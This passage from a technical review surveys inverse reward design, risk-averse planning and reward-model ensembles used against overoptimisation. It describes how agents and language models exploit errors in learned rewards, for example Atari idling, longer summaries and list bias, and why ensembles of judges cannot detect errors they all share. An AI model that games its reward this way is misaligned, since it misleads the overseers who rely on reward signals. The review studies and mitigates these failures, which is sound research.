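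Planning for the worst of several sampled rewards is how Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, kept a simulated robot out of lava. The robot's evidence was a reward function written by a designer who had only dirt, grass and a target in mind. Inverse reward design treats this written reward R̃ as a clue to the true reward R. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well where they test them:

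P(R̃ | R) ∝ exp(κ × the return under R of an agent that optimises R̃ on the training map)

Here κ measures the designer's reliability. The training map contains no lava, so changing the reward for lava doesn't change the robot's behaviour on it. Every possible lava reward therefore explains R̃ equally well, and the posterior over lava's reward is as wide as the prior. One approximation treats R̃ as κ demonstrations of the behaviour it produces on the training map, which turns the problem into ordinary IRL.

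On test maps with 5% lava, a robot that followed the written reward literally would drive through the lava. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when each terrain had its own indicator. In a harder version, the robot saw 50 numbers per cell and had no indicator for lava. It still avoided the lava if the designer's reward was a linear function of those numbers, but did much worse if the reward depended on a classifier that knew only the three familiar terrains.

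The robot can find the worst case among the sampled rewards once for a whole path or separately at every step. Suppose one sampled reward gives −10 for lava and 0 for mud, and another gives the reverse. A path over one cell of each has a return of −10 under both rewards, but taking the minimum at every step gives −20, a return that neither reward gives. The step-by-step version still worked better in tests by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They suspect that this is because each dangerous terrain only has to be captured by some sample, whereas the whole-path version needs a single sample that captures all the dangers.

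### Caution needs a point of comparison

Adding 100 to the return of every route under one candidate reward can change which route has the best worst case, though it doesn't change which has the highest average. A cautious agent therefore needs a reference point for each reward.

Suppose a demonstrator crossed three white cells and no red ones, and two reward functions remain plausible. The agent can retrace the three white cells or take a shortcut over one red cell.

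| | White costs 5, red costs 6 | White costs 1, red costs 8 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | −6 | −8 | −8 |
| White cells | −15 | −3 | −15 |
| Shortcut, relative to the demonstrator | +9 | −5 | −5 |
| White cells, relative to the demonstrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shortcut is safer when judged by its return, but the white cells are safer when judged by how far the agent might fall short of the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues found the same reversal when they gave BROIL one demonstration in a red and white gridworld and set λ to 0. With the same 2,000 posterior samples, the agent went through a red cell under the first criterion and avoided red cells entirely under the second.

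Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. If every reward function gives the starting state a value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Comparing each path with typical behaviour on the training map worked best, probably because the test maps were similar to that map. The researchers expect the best reference point to depend on the situation.

### Bounding how much a policy could lose

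A posterior can also be used to check an existing policy. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, bound the policy's loss with the calculation that ActiveVaR later applied to single states. With 1,000 sampled reward functions, the 950th-smallest loss estimates the 95th percentile. To be 95% confident of not underestimating it, they use the 961st. This calculation assumes independent samples, but successive samples from a random walk are correlated.

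In tests on 200 random 9-by-9 grids, the bound was at or above the true loss 98% of the time after a single demonstration. An older bound, which doesn't rely on a posterior, was about 150 times looser and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to become as tight. The new bound depends on the model of the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time but the learner assumed near-perfect choices (κ = 50), the bound often fell below the true loss. Values of κ up to 10 avoided this problem.

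A simulated driving task shows why the worst conceivable reward can be a poor basis for judging policies. Brown and Niekum gave the learner one demonstration of safe driving with random lane changes, then had it evaluate three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on the 95th-percentile loss | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
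| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last. It assumes that the reward depends entirely on the feature where a policy differs most from the demonstration, and the safe driver differs a lot in how often it uses the right lane. The posterior gives little weight to a reward based only on lane use, because that reward wouldn't explain why the demonstrator avoided cars.

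Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) applied such checks to Atari games in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*. Their method, Bayesian REX, learns from ranked demonstrations. It represents the reward as a weighted sum of 64 learned features of the screen and samples only the weights, so a laptop can draw 100,000 reward functions in about five minutes.

One of the policies evaluated on Beam Rider did nothing, which kept the game running until it timed out. It scored no points, but its average predicted return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for the best of four partly trained players. The 5th percentile of its predicted return was −1,557, compared with 31.5 for that player. Most sampled rewards apparently gave a little for every step survived, but some penalised the policy heavily, a disagreement that is visible in the 5th percentile but not in the average.

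### Optimising for the bad cases

BROIL chooses a policy instead of checking an existing one. In small environments with known dynamics, its objective becomes a linear programme, which a laptop can solve for thousands of states in a few hundred seconds.

The resulting policy may randomise. Suppose a robot must cross either lava or mud, and it has the two sampled rewards from before, one giving −10 for lava and 0 for mud, and the other the reverse. Either crossing has a worst case of −10, but choosing by coin toss has an expected return of −5 under both rewards. If lava really is the bad terrain, the robot still drives into it half the time, because BROIL is cautious about which reward is true but averages over the randomness within each run. In a test on ageing machines with uncertain breakdown costs, the policy planned with the mean reward never replaced parts. The policy planned for the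 worst 1% sometimes replaced them in the middle two of four stages, and always did in the last.

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended BROIL to continuous control. The new method, PG-BROIL, runs the current policy, computes its return under every sampled reward, and gives extra weight to the rewards that give the lowest returns. With λ = 0.8 and a tail of 5%, these rewards count six times as much as the others, relative to their probability.

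In one task, a simulated robot had to collect rubbish and avoid a grey border, learning from only three comparisons of human-driven runs. With PG-BROIL, the robot collected 8.4 pieces on average and almost never entered the border. When it planned with the mean of a posterior learned in the same way, it collected 1.6. The mean reward function assigned about as much reward to the white floor as to rubbish, so the robot had little incentive to collect any. Many of the sampled reward functions penalised the white floor, so a cautious robot couldn't rely on the floor for reward.

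This doesn't contradict the argument that the mean reward is enough for maximising expected return, because that argument is about the average over all plausible rewards. Each of these tasks had one true reward, which may happen to favour caution. Javed and colleagues also reported results for the best value of λ, here and in the Atari game Boxing. In a reaching task, PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in a region that no demonstration had entered, compared with 13.5 for a policy trained on the mean reward. Both spent about as long at the target. But the test assumed that the region was dangerous. Training could also become unstable when λ was close to zero. In one navigation task, λ = 0 gave a worse average and a worse tail than λ = 0.2.

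### Caution on a hundred random grids

In 2026, Bajgar and colleagues tested CVaR planning on the same 100 random grids they used to check QVIRL's calibration. They planned with the posteriors from ValueWalk, which is nearly exact, and from the faster approximations QVIRL and AVRIL. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to the optimal policy under the true reward, but scores under other rewards can exceed 100. The last two columns use ValueWalk's posterior for every policy.

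| Planning method | True return | Average over the posterior | Worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |
| Truly optimal policy | 100 | 64.0 | −4.1 |

With the nearly exact posterior, caution improved the tail by 2.2 points and left the true return almost unchanged. With QVIRL, the tail improved by only 0.7 points, while the true return fell by 3.9 and the average over the posterior by 16.8. Both tail gains are smaller than the standard errors, which range from 2.3 to 3.9, although a grid-by-grid comparison might be more precise. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the posterior's mean better than its tail, which CVaR planning relies on.

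Caution helped AVRIL far more, raising its true return from −22.2 to 36.7. But switching to either of the better posteriors and planning with the mean helped much more.

In a smaller example, the agent knows every reward in a gridworld almost exactly, except for one tile between it and the goal. The single demonstration is consistent with both crossing the tile and going around it. If the agent plans with the posterior mean, crossing has a Q-value of 8.0 and going around has 5.2, so it crosses. If it subtracts two standard deviations from each reward, a simpler form of caution than CVaR, the Q-value of crossing drops to 2.7 and the agent goes around. Subtracting one standard deviation would leave the two moves almost level, so the decision depends on how cautious the designer wants the agent to be.

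### When caution keeps the agent ignorant

In the table of random grids, the truly optimal policy has a return of −4.1 in the worst 10% of the posterior, not far above random behaviour at −17.1. It doesn't avoid the cells missing from the demonstrations, where the posterior allows large penalties. A safety check based on this posterior would therefore reject the best policy. That is reasonable given the evidence, since other grids that fit the same demonstrations do have penalties in those cells. But an agent that always follows the check will never find out whether its own grid has them.

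Brown and colleagues saw this happen with Bayesian REX on Breakout. A policy trained on the most probable reward scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. But the 5th percentile of the policy's return under the posterior was −370, the lowest of the six policies they compared. A policy that never released the ball scored nothing and had a 5th percentile of 1.0. Choosing the policy with the highest 5th percentile would have selected one that scored 41. The demonstrators had never reached the upper rows of bricks, so the posterior gave some probability to hitting them being bad.

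Two more rankings fixed the problem. Brown and colleagues added one run of the 401-point policy, ranked above all the demonstrations, and one run of the idle policy, ranked below them. The 5th percentiles changed to 289 for the 401-point policy and −13.5 for the idle one. To get the first ranking, they had to run the policy that looked most dangerous, which is harmless in a video game but might not be on a road.

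A cautious agent may not explore even when exploring risks little reward. In the earlier example, action A always gives 1, while B has a fixed but unknown payoff, which is 3 with probability 0.3 and −1 otherwise. Suppose the agent sees its payoffs and acts for 100 episodes. Always taking A yields 100. Trying B once and then keeping the better action yields 300 if B is good and 98 if it isn't. This second strategy yields 98 in the worst 70% of cases, so an agent that maximises CVaR over that fraction or a smaller one always takes A, giving up a possible gain of 200 to avoid a possible loss of 2.

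BROIL's mixture would solve this if the agent applied it to the total and planned for what it could learn. With a tail of 10%, trying B is worthwhile if λ is above 0.03, or above 0.30 if there are only ten episodes. So a small weight on the average is enough to make a cautious agent explore if it has enough time to use what it learns.

Caution is most appropriate when a mistake could be catastrophic or the agent would never learn that it had made one. In the BROIL paper, Brown and colleagues contrast a car that detects an unfamiliar object on the road with a vacuuming robot that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the robot has little to lose by carrying on.

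An agent that can ask questions can learn about unfamiliar things without acting recklessly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, since their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava. ActiveVaR uses caution to choose the questions. Brown and colleagues give the example of a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table. The person may want it in the centre, anywhere on the table, or above a particular cup. The robot can ask for another demonstration in the arrangement where its guess could turn out worst. ActiveVaR also ignores dangers that the agent can't avoid. In a small gridworld, an agent using a rule based on uncertainty about the demonstrator's actions asked twice about cells from which every route crossed the same unknown terrain. With ActiveVaR, the agent asked about that terrain once, then about a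 terrain it could avoid.

### How the prior defines danger

Where demonstrations provide no evidence, the prior determines how low the reward is in the bad cases. Suppose that crossing an unfamiliar tile saves 3 units of reward compared with going around it, and that the tile's own reward has a normal distribution with a mean of −1. The CVaR over the worst 10% is the mean minus about 1.75 standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 1, this is −2.75, so a cautious agent crosses. With a standard deviation of 3, it is about −6.3, so the agent goes around. An agent that plans with the mean crosses in both cases.

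The random grids were a favourable test because the learner's prior was the same distribution that generated the rewards. A prior that is too narrow can make an unsafe policy look safe, and one that is too wide may keep the agent from going anywhere new.

The features that the reward can depend on are also part of the prior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, for example, a weighted sum of them probably couldn't represent what the designer wanted. Their classifier experiment had a similar weakness. If the classifier labels a lava cell as dirt, every sampled reward gives that cell the reward for dirt, so both worst-case and CVaR planning treat it as dirt.

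## Whether reward ensembles prevent or hide the exploitation of reward errors

If every sampled reward function treats a lava cell as dirt, the functions have a shared error, meaning they are all wrong in the same direction. Because they agree, the agent can't detect the error from their average or their disagreement. Shared errors do more damage the harder the agent optimises, because it becomes more likely to find bad behaviour that the learned reward overrates. Most of the evidence on this comes from RLHF, where researchers have trained ensembles of reward models on comparisons and then optimised language models against them.

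### Measuring overoptimisation

Optimising a language model against a fixed reward model usually improves its outputs at first. Beyond some point, the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs falls, which is called overoptimisation. Observing it requires a measure of true quality, and asking people to judge the outputs at every stage would be expensive. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced people with a large "gold" reward model. They used it to label the better response in each of many pairs and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and scored the outputs with both reward models. If the proxy's score rises while the gold score falls, the language model is exploiting errors in the proxy.

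The simplest way to optimise a learned reward is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the user receives the one with the highest learned reward. Researchers measure how far optimisation moves the model from the original by the KL divergence between them, which for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is 3.2 for 64 responses and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning usually moves the model much further from the original.

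### Rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three rules for turning an ensemble's scores into one reward: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose five reward models score three responses to the same prompt:

| Response | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance | True quality |
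|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bad answer that one model overrates | 0, 0, 0, 0, 8 | 1.6 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Bad answer that all five overrate | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Averaging the models' rewards is safe only if their errors roughly cancel. Here, a single faulty model gives a bad answer a higher mean reward than the correct one. Taking the minimum puts the correct answer first again, since it needs only one model that doesn't score the bad answer too highly. Subtracting the variance works if the models disagree where they are wrong, but the size of the penalty is uncertain because a variance estimated from five models has a typical error of about 71%, according to Hahami and colleagues.

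The pessimistic effective reward equals the mean reward if an adversary can't change the agent's beliefs at all, and the minimum reward if the adversary can change them without limit. For normally distributed rewards, subtracting the right multiple of the variance from the mean gives the pessimistic effective reward exactly.

None of the rules helps with the answer that all five models overrate, because its scores have no variance and the lowest is as wrong as the highest.

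Taking the minimum across reward models also requires a common reference point, as cautious planning does. Training on comparisons determines only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so one model may score every response 5 points lower than the others do and supply the minimum almost every time. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

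### Success with simulated preferences

Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters, proxies with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and a language model with 1.4 billion. The proxies learned from the gold model's choices on 46,000 prompts. Because human annotators often disagree on about a quarter of comparisons or more, the researchers also repeated the tests after flipping 25% of the choices at random. The five members of each ensemble started from the same pretrained model and trained on the same data, and differed only in the initial weights of the final layer and the order of the data.

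In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models ended with gold scores about 30% higher than the average single model's. The gain rose to as much as 75% when some training labels were flipped. Combining the ensemble's rewards by taking their minimum or penalising their variance led to no overoptimisation, but taking their mean led to some when the labels were noisy.

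In reinforcement learning, which was a harder test, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation on their own but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model and noisy labels, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance fell considerably.

Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the members disagreed during training. With noisy labels, the variance between them grew by a factor of about 2.5 when the language model optimised the mean, but by only about 20% under the variance penalty. So optimising the mean led the language model towards responses that some members scored much higher than others, even though the mean contains no bonus for uncertainty.

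The set-up made shared errors less likely than they would be if the preferences came from people. The gold model defined quality, so learning its quirks didn't count as an error. But if people judge long answers too favourably, every reward model trained on their choices may learn to overrate length. The noise was also random, so it didn't consistently favour any kind of bad response.

### A weaker result with human preferences

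Eisenstein and colleagues used human judgements and compared two kinds of ensemble. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each one as a reward model with five more seeds, giving 25 reward models per task and size. A pretrain ensemble contains five models with different pretraining, while the members of a fine-tune ensemble share their pretraining, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.

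The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. On new examples like those in the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 responses for the Reddit or dialogue task, they picked different ones more than half the time. Held-out accuracy therefore doesn't show how a reward model will behave under optimisation.

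For the largest models, the researchers measured how often the best-of-n Reddit summary beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Fine-tune ensemble, mean | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble, mean | 90.0% |

Taking the mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall. With smaller models, the more cautious rules did slightly better on Reddit summaries.

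Under reinforcement learning, overoptimisation was most common with single models and still frequent with fine-tune ensembles. It was rarest with pretrain ensembles, where it appeared only with members of the smallest size. But the judge in these tests was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it could share their errors. Judging with a different language model, not trained on that data, revealed more overoptimisation.

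Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for changes in the outputs that no ensemble had prevented:

| Task | Change after reinforcement learning with a pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|
| Helpful replies | About half the replies contained lists, compared with 8% in the human data |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became twice as long and copied about twice as much from the post |
| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers |

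Language models trained on the ensemble's individual members changed in similar ways. In the human data, preferred Reddit summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but the reward models learned this difference and reinforcement learning amplified it. A bias toward lists also appeared, even though lists were equally common among preferred and rejected replies. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members extrapolate in the same wrong direction when outputs are far from their training data, where ensembles tend to understate uncertainty.

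Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the exploitation of reward errors, while Coste and colleagues reported that cautious ensembles practically eliminated overoptimisation. The human data are one likely reason for the difference. Another is that Eisenstein and colleagues trained roughly to convergence at each strength of the KL penalty. Coste and colleagues measured their results during training, when the language model might not yet have found all the errors it could exploit at a given KL divergence.

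### Why averaging leaves the shared part

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these results by separating the error that the members share from the error that they don't. Treat each judge's score as the true quality of a response plus an error. If there are J judges, each error has variance σ² and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ, then

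variance of the average error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

average disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

Disagreement here means the variance of the scores that different judges give the same response. This disagreement and the error in the judges' average add up to σ², so for a given number of equally accurate judges, less disagreement means more error in the average.

With five judges and ρ = 0.6, the variance of the average error is 0.68σ², about the same as with 1.5 independent judges (1/0.68). Adding judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 0.6σ². Reducing ρ to 0.3 with the same five judges would lower the variance to 0.44σ². Lower correlation is a plausible reason why different pretraining helped in the experiments of Eisenstein and colleagues.

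Optimisation makes the remaining error worse because it selects responses partly for their errors. Let v be the variance of the average error. If the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement of the best-scoring of n responses is at most

√(2v log n).

The proof starts from the fact that, for any positive t, the largest of n errors is at most log(Σ exp(t × error))/t. The expected value of that expression is at most log(n)/t + tv/2. This sum is smallest at t = √(2 log(n)/v), where it equals the bound.

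The table below applies this to the best of 64 responses. The last two columns are exact averages, assuming that the errors and true quality are normally distributed, and that true quality is independent of the errors and also has variance σ².

| Judges | Disagreement | Bound on overstatement | Average overstatement | True quality of the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | none | 2.9σ | 1.7σ | 1.7σ |
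| Five, ρ = 0.6 | 0.32σ² | 2.4σ | 1.2σ | 1.8σ |
| Unlimited, ρ = 0.6 | 0.40σ² | 2.2σ | 1.1σ | 1.9σ |
| Five, ρ = 0.3 | 0.56σ² | 1.9σ | 0.9σ | 2.0σ |
| Five, ρ = 0 | 0.80σ² | 1.3σ | 0.4σ | 2.1σ |

A perfect judge would choose a response with a quality of 2.3σ. Using five judges instead of one, with a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between their errors, lowers the average overstatement by about a quarter but raises the quality of the chosen response by only a tenth. An ensemble's scores can therefore overstate quality much less even when the responses it chooses are not much better.

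Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 settings with normal errors, and the bound held in all of them. The average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the bound. Their second bound, 2√(2v log n), limits how much worse the chosen response can be than the best available one. It is very loose, since the simulated loss never exceeded 12% of it.

The normal model explains overstatement but not the decline in true quality that defines overoptimisation. In the model, choosing from more responses always improves expected quality, however correlated the judges are. A decline requires errors that grow faster than quality as optimisation continues, which can happen when the language model moves towards responses unlike those the reward models were trained on. Afrin and Shihab extend their bound to a search that reacts to earlier scores, but only if the errors keep the same properties at every step. They warn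 that repeated training can violate this condition.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

If five judges all give a response a score of 3, its quality may be 3, with no error, or 0, with a shared error of 3. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this. For any function h of the response whose average is zero, adding h to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error changes the shared error but leaves all the scores the same. Every statistic computed from the scores, including the disagreement, also stays the same. Detecting the shared error therefore requires information from outside the ensemble, or further assumptions about how the errors arise.

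A reward ensemble learned from one demonstration faces the same limit. If all its members extrapolate a low reward to C3 on the nine-cell grid, their agreement isn't evidence that C3 is worthless.

An outside check could be a person, a program that verifies answers, or a judge that isn't part of the ensemble. If the check is noisy, subtracting its estimate of quality from each judge's score adds the check's error to every score, which looks exactly like an error the judges share. In one simulation, the average error of four judges had a variance of 0.625, but the variance appeared to be 1.63 when measured against a check with an error variance of 1.

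Two independent checks solve this problem in principle. Subtracting each check's estimate from the ensemble's score gives two differences for each response. The covariance of these differences contains the ensemble's error variance, while the checks' errors cancel out on average. This method gave 0.62 in the same simulation. Finding independent checks is harder. Afrin and Shihab compared the scores of two reward models from different model families and found a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where at least one of the models must therefore be a poor measure of quality.

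They also derive a guaranteed limit on overstatement that requires only scores within a fixed range and two suitable checks, not normally distributed errors. The limit was uninformative on the mathematics problems. With 80 pairs of responses, the estimated error variance was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61. Useful precision would require about 100,000 pairs.

### Audits with real judges

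In one audit, Afrin and Shihab combined four reward models from three model families and measured their errors against a fifth from another family. The four were worth about 1.5 independent judges. This estimate may be too low, because any error in the fifth model counts as an error shared by the other four. Afrin and Shihab also cite a study by Kohli in which nine judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes.

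Choosing among 32 responses by the average score of four judges, instead of one judge's score, reduced the overstatement of the chosen response's quality by 33% for one language model and 46% for another. The gap in quality between the chosen response and the best available one shrank by only 10% and 16%. The normal model predicts this pattern, but the audit compared particular sets of judges, so which judges were added could also have mattered.

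Another audit avoided this problem by testing every combination of five judges on mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each problem. Across 120 test problems, the five judges together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8).

| Rule | Problems with a correct answer chosen |
|---|---|
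| Best single judge | 7.5% |
| Mean | 10.0% |
| Minimum | 10.8% |
| Mean minus a disagreement penalty | 10.8% |
| Weights chosen to minimise the variance of the error | 10.8% |

The differences between the rules are small enough to be due to chance, and much smaller than the gap between any of them and an ideal rule. An ideal rule would have solved about 37% of the problems, since at least one of the 32 answers was correct for that share.

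### Newer methods and cheaper substitutes

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to estimate the uncertainty of a reward model: an ensemble of small heads on a frozen language model, an ensemble of separately fine-tuned adapters, dropout, and a Bayesian linear layer. Each method predicts a range for the reward of a response. Its prediction for a pair of responses counts as confident if their ranges don't overlap. A method scores higher for confident predictions that are right and lower for confident ones that are wrong.

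No method was consistently best. The Bayesian layer did best in most settings but fell behind the ensemble of heads on one of three training sets. The size and starting point of the underlying model mattered more than the method. Methods that kept the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model.

That advice may conflict with the findings of Eisenstein and colleagues. Heads on one frozen reward model can be accurate on a benchmark and still inherit all of that model's blind spots. Gleave and Irving similarly suspected that their own ensemble members were too alike. *RewardUQ* can't settle this, because it tested the uncertainty estimates on fixed pairs of responses. It didn't optimise a language model against them, which might have exposed their errors.

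Pretraining several reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for substitutes that need less. Weight averaging, which Ramé and colleagues applied to reward models in 2024, merges the weights of several fine-tuned models into one network that takes no more compute to run than a single model. Hahami and colleagues point out that this gains robustness but loses the information about where the models disagree. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, work on both weight averaging and adapters had used only models that shared their pretraining, so it had not tested the more diverse ensembles, whose members are pretrained separately.

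GX-Chen and colleagues tried to use several unreliable judges without averaging them. Their method, ROSA, scores a set of responses by the best one under each reward function. They trained a two-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems, each with a panel of eight judges. A judge gave a reward of 1 to any response that matched its own answer. Depending on the run, six, three or one of the eight had the correct answer, and training used no information about which. ROSA was less affected by the wrong judges than ordinary training was, and it also did better than using the minimum reward or the mean minus one standard deviation.

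Combining the judges' rewards cautiously can fail in this test. If the judges have different answers, no response satisfies all of them, so the minimum reward is zero for every response and the language model has nothing to learn from. When three of the eight judges are right and the others reject the correct response, its rewards have a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.48. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives the correct response a score of −0.11, which is lower than the score of 0 for a response that all eight judges reject.

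At least one judge was right in every run, so the experiment doesn't show that ROSA can overcome an error that all judges share. The models trained with ROSA also solved more unseen competition problems, when a problem counted as solved if any of several attempts was correct. This measure favours models that give varied answers.

### When an ensemble could make things worse

Agreement between reward models can create false confidence. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same biases in every member of an ensemble. In one example, every member gave a positive score to a long reply that didn't answer the question. Developers could plausibly trust such agreement and drop other checks, but these experiments didn't test whether they do.

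An error shared by every model in an ensemble produces no disagreement to reveal it, but a single reward model with the same error wouldn't reveal it either. An ensemble that only supplies the reward is therefore no worse in this respect. It can be worse if developers use agreement as a filter, for example by keeping only the responses on which all the models agree. The filter would remove errors that averaging might have corrected and keep the shared ones. Developers could address this directly by using outside checks on responses with high scores and little disagreement, as well as on disputed ones.

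Asking for more training data where judges disagree doesn't target the errors they share either, though it may help in other ways. In a small experiment by Afrin and Shihab, language models trained on prompts with high disagreement scored 0.023 higher than models trained on random prompts. With three training runs per group, the 95% interval for the difference was −0.023 to 0.069.

Too much pessimism can reduce performance, but the measurements are mixed. Coste and colleagues warn that the minimum can be too conservative, but found no such loss in their tests. Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior to the other rules, though the differences between rules were generally small. The clearest case is the noisy judges, where ROSA did better with the same eight judges and no pessimism.

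Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, lowers a reinforcement learning agent's estimate of an action's value when five Q-value estimates or several simulated annotators disagree. In a 10-by-10 grid world with misleading rewards in "trap" cells, this cut visits to the traps by 93.6%, while the mean reward per episode fell from 166 to 1.2. The ordinary agent visited traps about 43 times per episode. If each visit gave 4 points, as in the standard version of the grid, the traps account for nearly all of its reward, so most of the fall isn't a real loss. But reaching the goal is worth 10 points, so it is unclear how often the cautious agent got there.

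The usual reply to the criticism that ensembles are too pessimistic is to make the caution adjustable. A variance penalty allows this through its weight, whereas taking the minimum reward across members has no setting to adjust. Coste and colleagues found that a wide range of weights worked well, but a weight that suits one ensemble may be wrong for another, because the variance depends on how similar the members are as well as on how uncertain the reward is.

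Optimism could steer the agent towards reward errors. With β = 1, the optimistic formula of Hahami and colleagues gives the bad answer with scores of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 8 an effective reward of 6.4, compared with a mean of 1.6. The correct answer stays at 1. So far this argument rests on the formula alone, because Hahami and colleagues ran no experiments. The closest measurement comes from the drone experiment by Merk and colleagues, where adding a bonus for disagreement lowered the score, though possibly by chance.

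The reply is that an optimistic agent exposes such errors, which new comparisons can then correct, as in RUNE. Coste and colleagues kept their reward models fixed and leave open whether ensembles would help as much if the models learned from new comparisons during training. An agent with only a few demonstrations has no new comparisons to correct its errors.
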